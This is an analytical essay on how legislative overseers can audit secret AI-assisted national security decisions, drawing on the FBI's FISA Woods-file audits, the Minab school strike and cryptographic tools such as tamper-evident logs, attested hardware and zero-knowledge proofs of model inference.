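Secrecy is an old problem for overseers, and AI adds to it. In *The Double Black Box*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) describes an outer box, the secrecy around security agencies, and an inner box, the AI system, whose workings even its users find hard to interpret. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, she explained that courts and legislatures already struggle with the outer box. They may defer to the agencies because they know less and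 often depend on the agencies for information.

The black boxes of national security and AI make each other harder to see into. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, gives some of the book's examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

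Decomposed services help with the inner box, because the committee can use the specimen record without understanding any of the networks. But the record is secret, so it stays inside the outer box. A more detailed record also contains more secrets, which gives the ministry a stronger argument for withholding it.

At the panel, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether generally accurate AI differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use. The question is fair, since a committee can't directly observe a human analyst's reasoning either. But a committee can't tell from general accuracy whether a particular decision was a mistake. It needs the evidence in the case, which secrecy can keep from it whether an analyst or a program did the work.

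### What keeps the record from the committee

Classification limits who may read a document and whom they may tell. If the committee's members have clearance, they can read the trace but can't show it to an outside engineer or the data centre's customers, who might recognise a mistake. A document usually takes the classification of its most sensitive part. Assessor B worked mainly from power data and satellite images, but B's trace includes a summary of intercept 17, which could make the whole trace as secret as the intercept.

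A clearance also rarely covers everything. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and permission to read one gives no right to read another. Suppose a committee member may see satellite images but not intercepts, so the ministry blacks out assessor A's inputs and one of B's. The member can't tell that the blacked-out items overlap, and might well conclude that the two assessors reached the same view from separate evidence. A colleague cleared for intercepts but not images would notice the overlap, but couldn't judge whether the images alone justified B's vote.

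If the ministry grants access one compartment at a time, the only people who can read the whole record may be the ones under investigation. Dividing the work into services could make such restrictions easier to arrange. Drexler advises giving each service only the information its task requires, and a ministry could use the same boundaries to limit each overseer to one service's trace. An index could partly remedy this by giving each item the same number wherever it appears and leaving out its contents. If the number 17 appeared twice, the committee would know that both entries referred to the same item, without seeing what it was. Cryptographic methods can go further.

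Some of the record may belong to a contractor. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that technology companies might misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. If the supplier of assessors A and B treats its base model as a trade secret, the committee can't find out whether both yes votes came from the same model, and the ministry may not know either. Six services could have six suppliers, so the ministry would need to secure the right to this information in each contract before buying.

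Finally, the ministry usually chooses what to hand over. A committee that asks for "the file on the data centre" will receive whatever the ministry has put under that name. It can't ask for the drafting service's discarded options if it doesn't know that service exists. A decomposed system has an advantage here if the committee first gets a list of the services, because the committee can then check the file against the list. If the list has six services and the file has only five traces, the committee can see that something is missing.

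### The Carter Page applications

A well-documented test of secret records involves people instead of AI. When the FBI wants to wiretap or search a suspected agent of a foreign power inside the United States, it needs an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the process. (DOJ OIG is the office of the Justice Department's inspector general, an official who works inside the department but also reports to Congress.)

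A case agent writes a request, and supervisors and lawyers approve it first in the field office and then at headquarters. A Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application, and a second lawyer normally reviews it. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies the application, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves it. A judge on a special court then decides whether the facts show probable cause. The judge hears only from the government, and targets have generally had no chance to challenge the order afterwards.

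The FBI also requires a record of the grounds. In 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, and since 2001 the case agent has had to compile a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual statement. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form confirming that they checked the statements against the file. So the process has most of the features of the ministry's chain: limited tasks, a series of approval points and a stored record.

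In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of acting for Russia. Three renewals extended the surveillance to eleven months. Horowitz (2019), in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told a Senate committee that his office had found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application, and that by the last renewal there were 17. (He is not the Horowitz who worked on the West Point experiment.) Three separate, hand-picked teams had made these errors in one of the FBI's most sensitive investigations, even though they expected close scrutiny.

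All four applications left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told that agency about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. One of those meetings overlapped with facts the FBI was using against him. The applications relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, for the claim that Page was coordinating with the Russian government over the 2016 election. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on the reports. The investigators didn't pass this on to the Justice Department, and none of the renewals mentioned it.

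Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents and supervisors who prepared and checked the applications intended to mislead, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. He also blamed managers and senior officials, who often didn't know important facts about the case. Most approvers read the agents' account, not the evidence behind it. Extra approvers add little if they all rely on the same incomplete account, like a second official whose file also omits intercept 17.

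The judges had the same problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was the only body in the process from outside the executive branch, and it approved the surveillance four times. In its *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information*, the court says it learned of the errors largely thanks to the inspector general of the Justice Department, the same department that had applied for the surveillance. The department has since conceded that at least the last two applications didn't establish probable cause.

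Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, and it found some of its answers in the Woods file. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* lists the seven errors in the first application. A document in the file directly contradicted one of them, so anyone who compared the file with the application would have found it. The application stated that Steele had shared his election research only with the FBI and his client, but according to the file, he had told the FBI that he also gave it to the State Department.

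A missing document could be just as informative when a rule gave inspectors a reason to look for it. The FBI's rules required the agent who handled Steele to approve the application's description of his reliability, but the file contained no such approval. When the inspectors asked the agent, he said he would have refused to give it.

But five of the seven errors consisted wholly or partly of omissions, and a file that supports every statement in an application can't show what the application leaves out. The inspectors had to find those facts elsewhere in the government's records. The committee would face the same difficulty with the data centre if an analyst in another part of the ministry knew that the site was running weather models and never told anyone. All six traces could be complete and accurate, and the committee would find nothing wrong with them.

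### Twenty-nine more applications

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspector general's office chose 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices and tried to compare each with its Woods file. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all had problems, with an average of about 20 each and a high of about 65.

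The court then ordered the government to investigate. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. DOJ OIG sorted the errors as follows.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement differs from its source | 93 | The application had the target returning from a country of concern; the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | A review of records in July 2015 became one in November 2015 |
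| Typographical error | 38 | "will be ready" for "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The application traced information to a relative of the target; the file didn't |
| Wrong source | 15 | An informant's report became a search of social media |
| Material error | 4 | The application quoted the target's support for an organisation without adding that the target was trying to provoke the police |

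"Material" means relevant to whether there was probable cause. The inspectors found another 209 statements without adequate support in their files, though the FBI later located suitable documents elsewhere. In a later inventory of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had missing or incomplete files.

In *The FBI's FISA Mess*, Orpett and Wittes (2021) argue that the headlines made this sound worse than it was. They point out that most of the errors were technical and that the government's review found none that changed the outcome. In their view, the Page case showed a court being misled, while the audit showed sloppiness in a system meant to prevent that. They are less convincing on the missing files, which they put at 0.03% of the total when the correct figure is about 2.6%.

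The Washington Times (2020) reported that the government's review of the first 14 applications flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements, or 2.4%. The FBI said that this should give people confidence in the applications. But an application had about 189 statements on average, so if errors were independent, only about one application in a hundred would have none. This is the problem of small gaps in a long record again, and it explains how nearly every application had something wrong with it despite the low error rate for individual statements.

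It is harder to tell how serious the errors were. The Justice Department and the FBI decided for themselves which ones were material and whether they had affected the outcome, and the inspectors didn't assess those decisions. The inspectors also didn't look for facts that the applications had left out, so the audit can't show that the other targets' applications were free of the kind of error that mattered most in Page's. Orpett and Wittes are right that the audit doesn't show the FBI regularly misleading the court, but it wasn't designed to rule that out.

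The inspectors also did not choose the 29 applications at random. If they had, finding breaches of the procedures in every one would have given 95% confidence that at least 90% of all such applications had them too. Earlier checks by FBI and Justice Department reviewers also suggest that problems were common. They had looked at 42 applications from the same offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them.

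In those earlier reviews, the reviewers told field offices in advance which applications they would check, which gave agents time to find missing documents. The reviewers still found hundreds of problems. FBI headquarters received the field offices' reports but tracked them only to make sure that the offices had carried out the reviews, and nobody there used the results to assess whether the Woods procedures were working. This fits Power's criticism of auditing, because the FBI could show that it had performed the checks but had learned very little from them.

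The supervisors' signatures were also uninformative. Every supervisor had to certify that the file supported every statement in the application, but DOJ OIG found that the files generally held no evidence of how thorough their checks had been. With so many errors, some of those checks can't have been very careful. An auditor who saw only the signed forms would have concluded that the procedures were working well.

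Some of the gaps came from lax record-keeping rules. FBI policy required agents to create a Woods file but not to keep it, and files disappeared when agents moved to another office or closed a case. Some agents used a single file for an application and all its renewals, and removed documents that the latest version no longer needed, which left nothing to support statements in the earlier versions. A ministry could make the same mistake in software by letting each run of a service overwrite the previous run's trace.

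How much an overseer can check depends on access to the underlying evidence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent executive-branch agency whose members are cleared to read classified files. Klein (2021), in *Chairman's White Paper*, says that the board received everything it asked for, including 19 of the 29 applications almost in full. But it had no opportunity to review the underlying evidence. Klein could see that the applications were repetitive and hard to follow, and he could read the Justice Department's replies to the inspector general, but he couldn't check statements against their sources, which the inspectors had done.

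### What changed afterwards

The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions. The court appointed an outside lawyer, David Kris, to assess the government's plans, and he judged them insufficient. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge James Boasberg then required every new application to include an attestation of accuracy and barred FBI officials facing disciplinary proceedings from helping to draft applications.

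Several of the changes address weaknesses the inspectors found. Agents and supervisors must now affirm that the Justice Department's lawyers know of any information that might reasonably cast doubt on the case. Since July 2021, the facts have usually been sworn to by the field agent who knows the case, rather than by a manager at headquarters who typically didn't know them in detail. The department planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would check. It also began "completeness" reviews, which look for omissions. Klein counts 95 between May 2020 and March 2021. These reviews take a lot of lawyers' time because the reviewer has to search the underlying case as well as the file.

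It is difficult to tell how well this has worked. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications* reported that 30 accuracy reviews had found material errors or omissions in two applications, but both applications dated from 2019, before the reforms. More recently, Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans' information complied with the rules. However, the Justice Department itself determined that rate, and the searches used data from a different programme, which collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

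According to the Justice Department, the court received 257 applications in 2025, modified 82 of the proposed orders, denied 15 in part and rejected three outright. It therefore changed or refused something in 39% of cases. That rate is a sign of active review, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge may modify an order for legal reasons when every fact is right, or approve one when an important fact is missing.

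The reviewers' own access also remained limited. In a separate audit, which covered the FBI's national security lawyers, senior lawyers told DOJ OIG that the Justice Department would prevent more errors if it could review documents in the FBI's computer systems. The audit also found that the lawyers had no procedure to ensure they received every error notice the department sent to the court, which makes it harder for their office to learn from its mistakes.

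Records are useful to oversight only while someone has the job of reading them. In testimony to Congress, DOJ OIG (2023) warned that mistakes and abuses risked recurring without oversight from several bodies, including the privacy board and the FBI's internal auditors. CAFE's *Surveillance Unchecked at Kash Patel’s FBI* reports that President Trump's removal of the privacy board's Democratic appointees in January 2025 left it without a quorum. The FBI later closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which the attorney general had authorised in 2020 as one of the reforms. The Independent reported that the office's duties went to a division that also investigates shootings and misconduct by agents.

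### The school in Minab

Outsiders have learned much less about a US missile strike in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike.

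The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. The strike may have relied on information from before the wall went up, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

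On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether anyone had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. Maven, a US military targeting platform, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and uses machine learning to mark possible targets. Staff can then pass a possible target to the people who check it, match it with a weapon and approve an attack. This looks similar to the ministry's chain, with its separate steps and human approval, but outsiders can't tell from this outline what each step stores.

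The Pentagon had still not released its findings when a congressional human rights commission held a hearing on military AI in September. Outsiders knew who had probably fired the missile, but they had no official account of why it hit a school or whether Maven played any part. The Democrats couldn't force an answer with their letter, because members of a minority party cannot issue a subpoena by themselves.

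Even a clear answer to their question wouldn't establish the cause. If analysts had entered the building in a target list years earlier, Maven might have passed on their mistake. If they hadn't, the software might have misidentified the school as part of the base. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing that AI can also help to verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such a tool might have detected the wall, so the failure could have been not using one. To tell which of these happened, an investigator would need to know which images and lists each step used, how old they were, and who last checked them.

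The Pentagon's formal position is that people make decisions about lethal force. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that the people who command and operate them be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Patel objects that the directive doesn't explain what "appropriate" means or who decides. It also doesn't settle who is accountable if a system causes unlawful harm. An overseer with a complete record of a strike would therefore still lack a clear standard to judge it by.

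Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said that the faster pace of AI-assisted targeting can make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. Neither claim shows that this happened in Minab. Without the findings, outsiders can't know how much time the person who approved the strike had, or how recent their information was.

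The witnesses Military Times quotes were researchers, campaigners and a former officer. None was a serving official, so in Bovens's terms the forum had no actor to question. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than the government. Such sources can expose a scandal, but a committee can't rely on leaks to learn about ordinary mistakes.

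### What the Pentagon's auditors found

The Pentagon has an inspector general too, who in May 2026 published a review of how the department was carrying out its 2022 plan for reducing harm to civilians. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

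The end of the platform's funding matters most for an audit. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data on the accuracy of thousands of strikes, and an investigator would hope to find the answer in a system for such data. The inspector general reviewed the department's arrangements but not the decision to hit the school. The findings show a weaker system for learning about harm to civilians, but they don't establish whether anyone kept a good record of this strike.

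On 14 October, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a survey of officials from ten AI projects still in development. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the survey. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. A 2021 Pentagon memo had set out six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

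Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in operating the system. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so part of this uncertainty may be harmless. It would be more worrying in a project close to deployment, because developers who haven't planned for monitoring may not have built the necessary logs.

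The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so ten give only a rough picture. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The GAO's staffing figures don't depend on a sample. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and in February 2026 it had filled three of those posts. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI and address the staff shortage, but it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

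Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Committee cycles of months or years, which he called unacceptable, could certainly leave soldiers without useful tools. His argument is weaker when applied to record-keeping. An FBI agent spends a lot of time compiling a Woods file by hand, but software can log its inputs as it runs, and the stock market's audit trail suggests that storage is cheap. The greater drawback for a military is probably the risk that an enemy steals the log.

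### Access, records and independence

The two cases differ most in what somebody outside the chain of command was able to read and publish.

| | Surveillance warrants | Minab strike, up to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records | FBI policy requires a document for each factual statement | Annual reports on civilian casualties need not identify whether AI contributed |
| Access to the evidence | Inspector general read the files and other documents and questioned witnesses | Military investigators examined the strike; members of Congress had to ask the Pentagon |
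| Independence | Inspector general published the findings; a court ordered further reviews | Pentagon investigated its own forces and controlled publication |
| Public result | Detailed lists of errors, and two applications without probable cause | A statement that US forces were probably responsible |

Both processes divided the work among many people and required human approval, so that can't explain why outsiders learned so much more about the warrants. The record helped, but outsiders also needed access to it. The Woods files existed for years before the inspector general audited them, and in that time supervisors, internal reviewers and the court either didn't read them closely, did nothing useful with what they found, or never saw them.

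The court also had leverage over the FBI that Congress lacks over an air campaign. The FBI needs the court's approval for each new order, and must return within 90 days to continue surveillance of an American. After the Page case, the judges could demand reforms from an agency that would soon need their approval again. The Pentagon doesn't need a committee's permission for its next strike. Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but that requires a majority and is a slow way to respond to a single failure.

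Time may explain some of the difference. Horowitz published his report on the Page applications more than three years after the first order, while the hearing on military AI took place about seven months after the strike in Minab. The Pentagon may yet release a full account. The Page case also had unusual political importance, and investigators might never have reviewed a million documents for an ordinary target. The number of cases also matters. The surveillance court received 257 applications in 2025, but nobody could compile a Woods file by hand for each of several thousand strikes in a war.

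### Proposals for new duties

Deeks's plan, as Patel describes it, starts with Congress. A new law would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and require reports to Congress, as existing law does for covert action. The executive would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, and a joint committee would specialise in the subject.

Patel supports more reporting but points out that notification rules are written for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run in the background all day. Approval points could help, because each approval is an event that a law can refer to. For example, a law could require the ministry to notify the committee whenever an official approves an attack on a foreign site. That would work for the data centre, but much less well for 10,000 disconnections under one standing order, because the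 event to report would be the signing of the order.

Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to use what they would receive. Deeks suggests an expert board with clearance, which might fill that gap. Such a board would need more than clearance and all the documents it requests. The existing privacy board had both, but it didn't review the evidence behind the applications, and it later lost its quorum when a president removed some of its members.

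More of the record could probably become public than agencies claim. Congress has required the executive to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release, and Patel notes that even redacted versions have helped the public judge whether secret programmes were legal. She proposes similar reviews for opinions about AI in surveillance. An opinion is much easier to publish than a trace, because a court can explain a rule without identifying an informant or an intercept.

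At the September hearing, Klasing suggested adding information about AI to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. This would be a modest change to a report the law already requires, and Congress would at least know which incidents to ask about. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggested what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

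A report that AI contributed to a strike would not reveal what went wrong. In the data centre case, such a report would be true whether the intercept was forged, assessor A misread it, or the official ignored assessor C. The committee would learn more if the ministry had a duty like the FBI's to document a source for every fact that a service relied on and to keep the file. Given the Page case, someone in the ministry should also have to search for evidence against the proposal, including evidence that no service received, and sign a statement of what they found.

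## Can overseers verify a decision without seeing the secrets?

A duty to document every fact helps the committee only if it is allowed to read the documents, and the ministry will want to keep some of them secret. But the committee can answer several of its questions without reading everything. For example, it can find out whether anybody edited the legal opinion after the shutdown, or whether the official's file included assessor C's dissent, without knowing what was in intercept 17.

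### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency", a term Drexler suggested, for arrangements that enforce agreed limits on who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. The paper divides the problem into five components.

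| Component | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A postal worker delivers a sealed letter |
| Output privacy | Whoever receives a result can't work back to the information behind it | A town publishes its average income, but nobody can work out one resident's |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where information came from | A signature identifies the author of a letter |
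| Output verification | Somebody can check that the processing followed the rules | An auditor compares a payroll with the tax code |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | A safe-deposit box opens only with two keys |

The committee mainly needs output verification. Auditors normally have to see data to check it, which gives one more party a chance to misuse it and means somebody has to watch the auditor. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can reduce this problem by letting an auditor run an agreed test on hidden data and learn only the result. That would suit a committee with three staff and limited clearance.

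Such tools can also prove a single fact without revealing the secrets around it. A customer who shows a barman a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals their address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Assessor B's trace poses the same problem, since a summary of one intercept could make the whole trace too secret to release.

Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) applies the idea to security agencies. In his sketch, AI systems search rich data inside a sealed environment but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of narrow questions, and strong evidence gives them broader access. These controls limit what an agency learns about the public, whereas the committee wants to learn about the agency. Some of them would also work for that purpose. For example, Drexler suggests time windows that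 withhold tactical details from overseers while the details are sensitive and release them for scrutiny later.

Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as the main challenges. The committee would also have to watch who chooses which facts to reveal. Trask and colleagues call these tools "morally agnostic", and a ministry could use them to prove that an official signed every order without revealing how long the official spent on each.

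### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The simplest tool is a log that makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, changing even a comma produces a different one, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. When assessor A finishes, a logging program records A's inputs and output and computes their fingerprint. B's entry includes that fingerprint, C's entry includes the fingerprint of B's entry, and so on through the shutdown at 04:12. If someone later changes A's 85% to 95%, A's entry no longer matches the fingerprint in B's entry.

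The forger could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, which is easy for a ministry that holds the only copy of the log. So the ministry has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider as the decision proceeds. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but the outsider can use it to detect any later change to the entries recorded up to that point.

A Merkle tree does this for many records at once. The program combines fingerprints in pairs and repeats the process with the results until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To show that a file belongs to the log, the ministry supplies the file and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. That takes 14 fingerprints for a log of 10,000 disconnections and 24 for ten million. The committee would then have the fixed list it needs for random sampling, and could check each file it draws without seeing the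 others.

Plain fingerprints can leak short answers. Anyone who knows that assessor C answered either yes or no can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. A secure log therefore mixes a secret random number into each entry. The result is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare to a document in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read or swap the sealed entry, but the ministry can later open it with a key.

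This shows the committee that the record it receives is the one that existed on the night of the shutdown. The committee still has to trust that the ministry recorded the truth. Kroll and colleagues also point out that an organisation can commit to nonsense or destroy the key. The committee would then know that something was wrong, but not what the record had contained. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst about the missing file, as courts can when a party destroys evidence.

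Computing time is hardly an obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to the entire trace of a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds. The ministry would need to commit to much less data, because the committee mostly wants each service's inputs and outputs.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

A commitment to the answer "yes, 85%" doesn't show that version 4.2 of the assessor produced that answer, because an analyst could have typed it. Attested hardware addresses this by running the program in a protected part of the chip, which the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and the model, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The committee can compare this fingerprint with that of the version the ministry tested.

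The committee then knows which program ran without seeing the model or the intercepts. The signed statement must also cover the output, or the ministry could attach a genuine statement to a different answer. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in systems that include both an attestation and a mathematical proof but don't link them, so someone could replace either one.

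*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that attestation moves the trust to the chip's maker. The committee has to rely on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from, for example, its timing or power use. This is more worrying with a security ministry than with an ordinary company, because the ministry has the machine in its own building and may employ people whose job is breaking into such hardware. The method also works only on certain chips, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are not among them.

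In return, the ministry can run the model as usual, without shrinking it, converting it to another kind of arithmetic or proving each step of the calculation.

### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a contractor proves that she paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing the prices. For assessor A, the ministry would publish separate commitments to the model, the inputs and the output. It would then prove that running the committed model on the committed inputs gives the committed output.

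The prover turns every step of the calculation into equations and combines them into polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false calculation. The committee can run these checks on an ordinary computer. It doesn't have to trust the chip or the ministry's operators, but it needs reason to believe that the committed model is the one the ministry tested.

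Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports the overhead of zkLLM, an early system for language models, and *zkComposer* (2026) reports the overhead of zkGPT. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured a newer system, also called Sable, and describes Anthropic's FlashProve system. Song reports FlashProve's overhead.

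| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkGPT | About the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model | 148 seconds for 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as generating them | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times as long as computing them | No |
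| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters | About 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | Yes |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and the length of the text differ. Solberg and Song both propose alternatives to FlashProve, so they have a reason to stress its drawbacks.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated proofs of this kind as still requiring research because their cost was far beyond what is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offered them. But a ministry can afford much more per decision than a chatbot company can per reply. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Six such proofs for each of the 10,000 disconnections would cost $3,840, so cost isn't the main problem for models of this size. The ministry could also produce the proofs days after a decision, provided that it committed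 to everything at the time.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg intends them for models whose weights are already public. If the model were private, about 20,000 proofs would leak its weights. Three assessors built on one private model would need 30,000 proofs for the 10,000 disconnections, enough to leak its weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default its proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next.

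These proofs also need exact arithmetic, whereas AI models normally use rounded numbers that can come out slightly differently from one machine to another. Solberg therefore converts the model to an exact integer version. On one set of texts, the converted Qwen2.5-32B and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so a converted model can still be usable. But the ministry would have to use the converted version to make the decision, because if it converted the model only for the audit, it might prove a different answer from the one the official saw.

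A proof that assessor A answered yes also doesn't show how many times the ministry asked. Language models usually choose among likely words at random. If A has a 10% chance of answering yes each time, the chance of at least one yes in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The ministry could prove the yes and delete the other answers. Kroll and colleagues describe this risk for any program that makes random choices. They propose deriving those choices from a single number, called a seed, that the organisation can't control. Sable's proofs cover sampling from such a seed, but according to Solberg, FlashProve's don't cover sampling at all. Even with such a seed, the ministry could reword its instructions and try again, so the log needs to include every attempt.

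Song's own system avoids the conversion to integers and saves computation by proving only a random sample of the calculation. At its default settings, a response can pass even if almost half of its tokens break the sampling rule. That may be enough for a customer who suspects a supplier of substituting a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for assessor A. If A writes 500 tokens of reasoning and ends with "yes", changing that last token alters only 0.2% of the response, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

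### A consistent rule can still be wrong

If the ministry solves all of this and every proof is valid, the committee knows that the ministry applied its stated rule to the recorded inputs. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixes its rules beforehand and applies them the same way to every case. They add that this does not guarantee the rules are good policy.

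Proof of procedural regularity is still valuable. With random sampling, the committee had to read about 3,000 files to detect a violation rate of 0.1%. With a proof for each of the 10,000 disconnections, it could confirm without reading any files that two assessors had reported at least 90% confidence every time. Even a single unlawful exception would be hard to hide if the log was complete.

But the rule that two votes are enough might be a bad one, for example because both assessors use the same base model. Every proof would still be valid, just as each sale on the day of the flash crash could have complied with an instruction to ignore the price. The committee can only find such a fault by examining the rule itself.

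*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which the public could verify that secret records comply with secret rules, and in which nobody could back-date an entry. The public still could not judge whether a secret rule was reasonable, so someone outside the ministry has to read it. Cryptographic commitments make that reading more useful, because a court that orders the ministry to disclose the rule can check that it is the one the ministry used when it made the decision.

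In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) also objects that technical tools alone can't guarantee that a system is free of bias, because the causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Similarly, if the ministry's past investigations concentrated on one country, assessors trained on them might suspect that country's data centres too readily. A proof that the assessors ran correctly would not reveal this bias.

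### Does dividing the work help?

Results from narrow services may be faster to prove. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a system called zkPyTorch took 2.2 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an image-recognition network, but 150 seconds per token for the language model Llama-3 8B. If assessor B's job includes finding vehicles in satellite images, a small image model might do that part and keep its proof quick.

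This advantage is becoming less important because the methods have improved quickly. Sable's result works out to about 0.02 seconds per token for a model four times the size of Llama-3 8B, though on different hardware and without hiding the weights. Developers can also divide a proof without dividing the task. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a single model separately, in parallel, and links the proofs with fingerprints that take almost no computation.

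Decomposition helps more by letting the ministry prove something meaningful to the committee. If one large model takes in all the evidence and recommends a shutdown, a proof establishes only that the model made that recommendation. With six services, the ministry could prove that the legal service never received the intercepts, or that the file it sent to the official included C's finding. *VET Your Agent* (2025) shows how to combine proofs for separate components into one proof for a whole trace. Each service's privacy still depends on its own proof, so a proof that leaks information could expose that service's secrets.

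Kroll and colleagues also suggest proving what a program would have done with different inputs, such as whether a credit score would have been the same for an applicant of the other sex. The committee could ask for a proof of how assessor B would have voted without the summary of intercept 17. If the vote would have been different, the committee knows the intercept mattered without having read it. This test is much clearer for a service with a short list of inputs than for a system with thousands.

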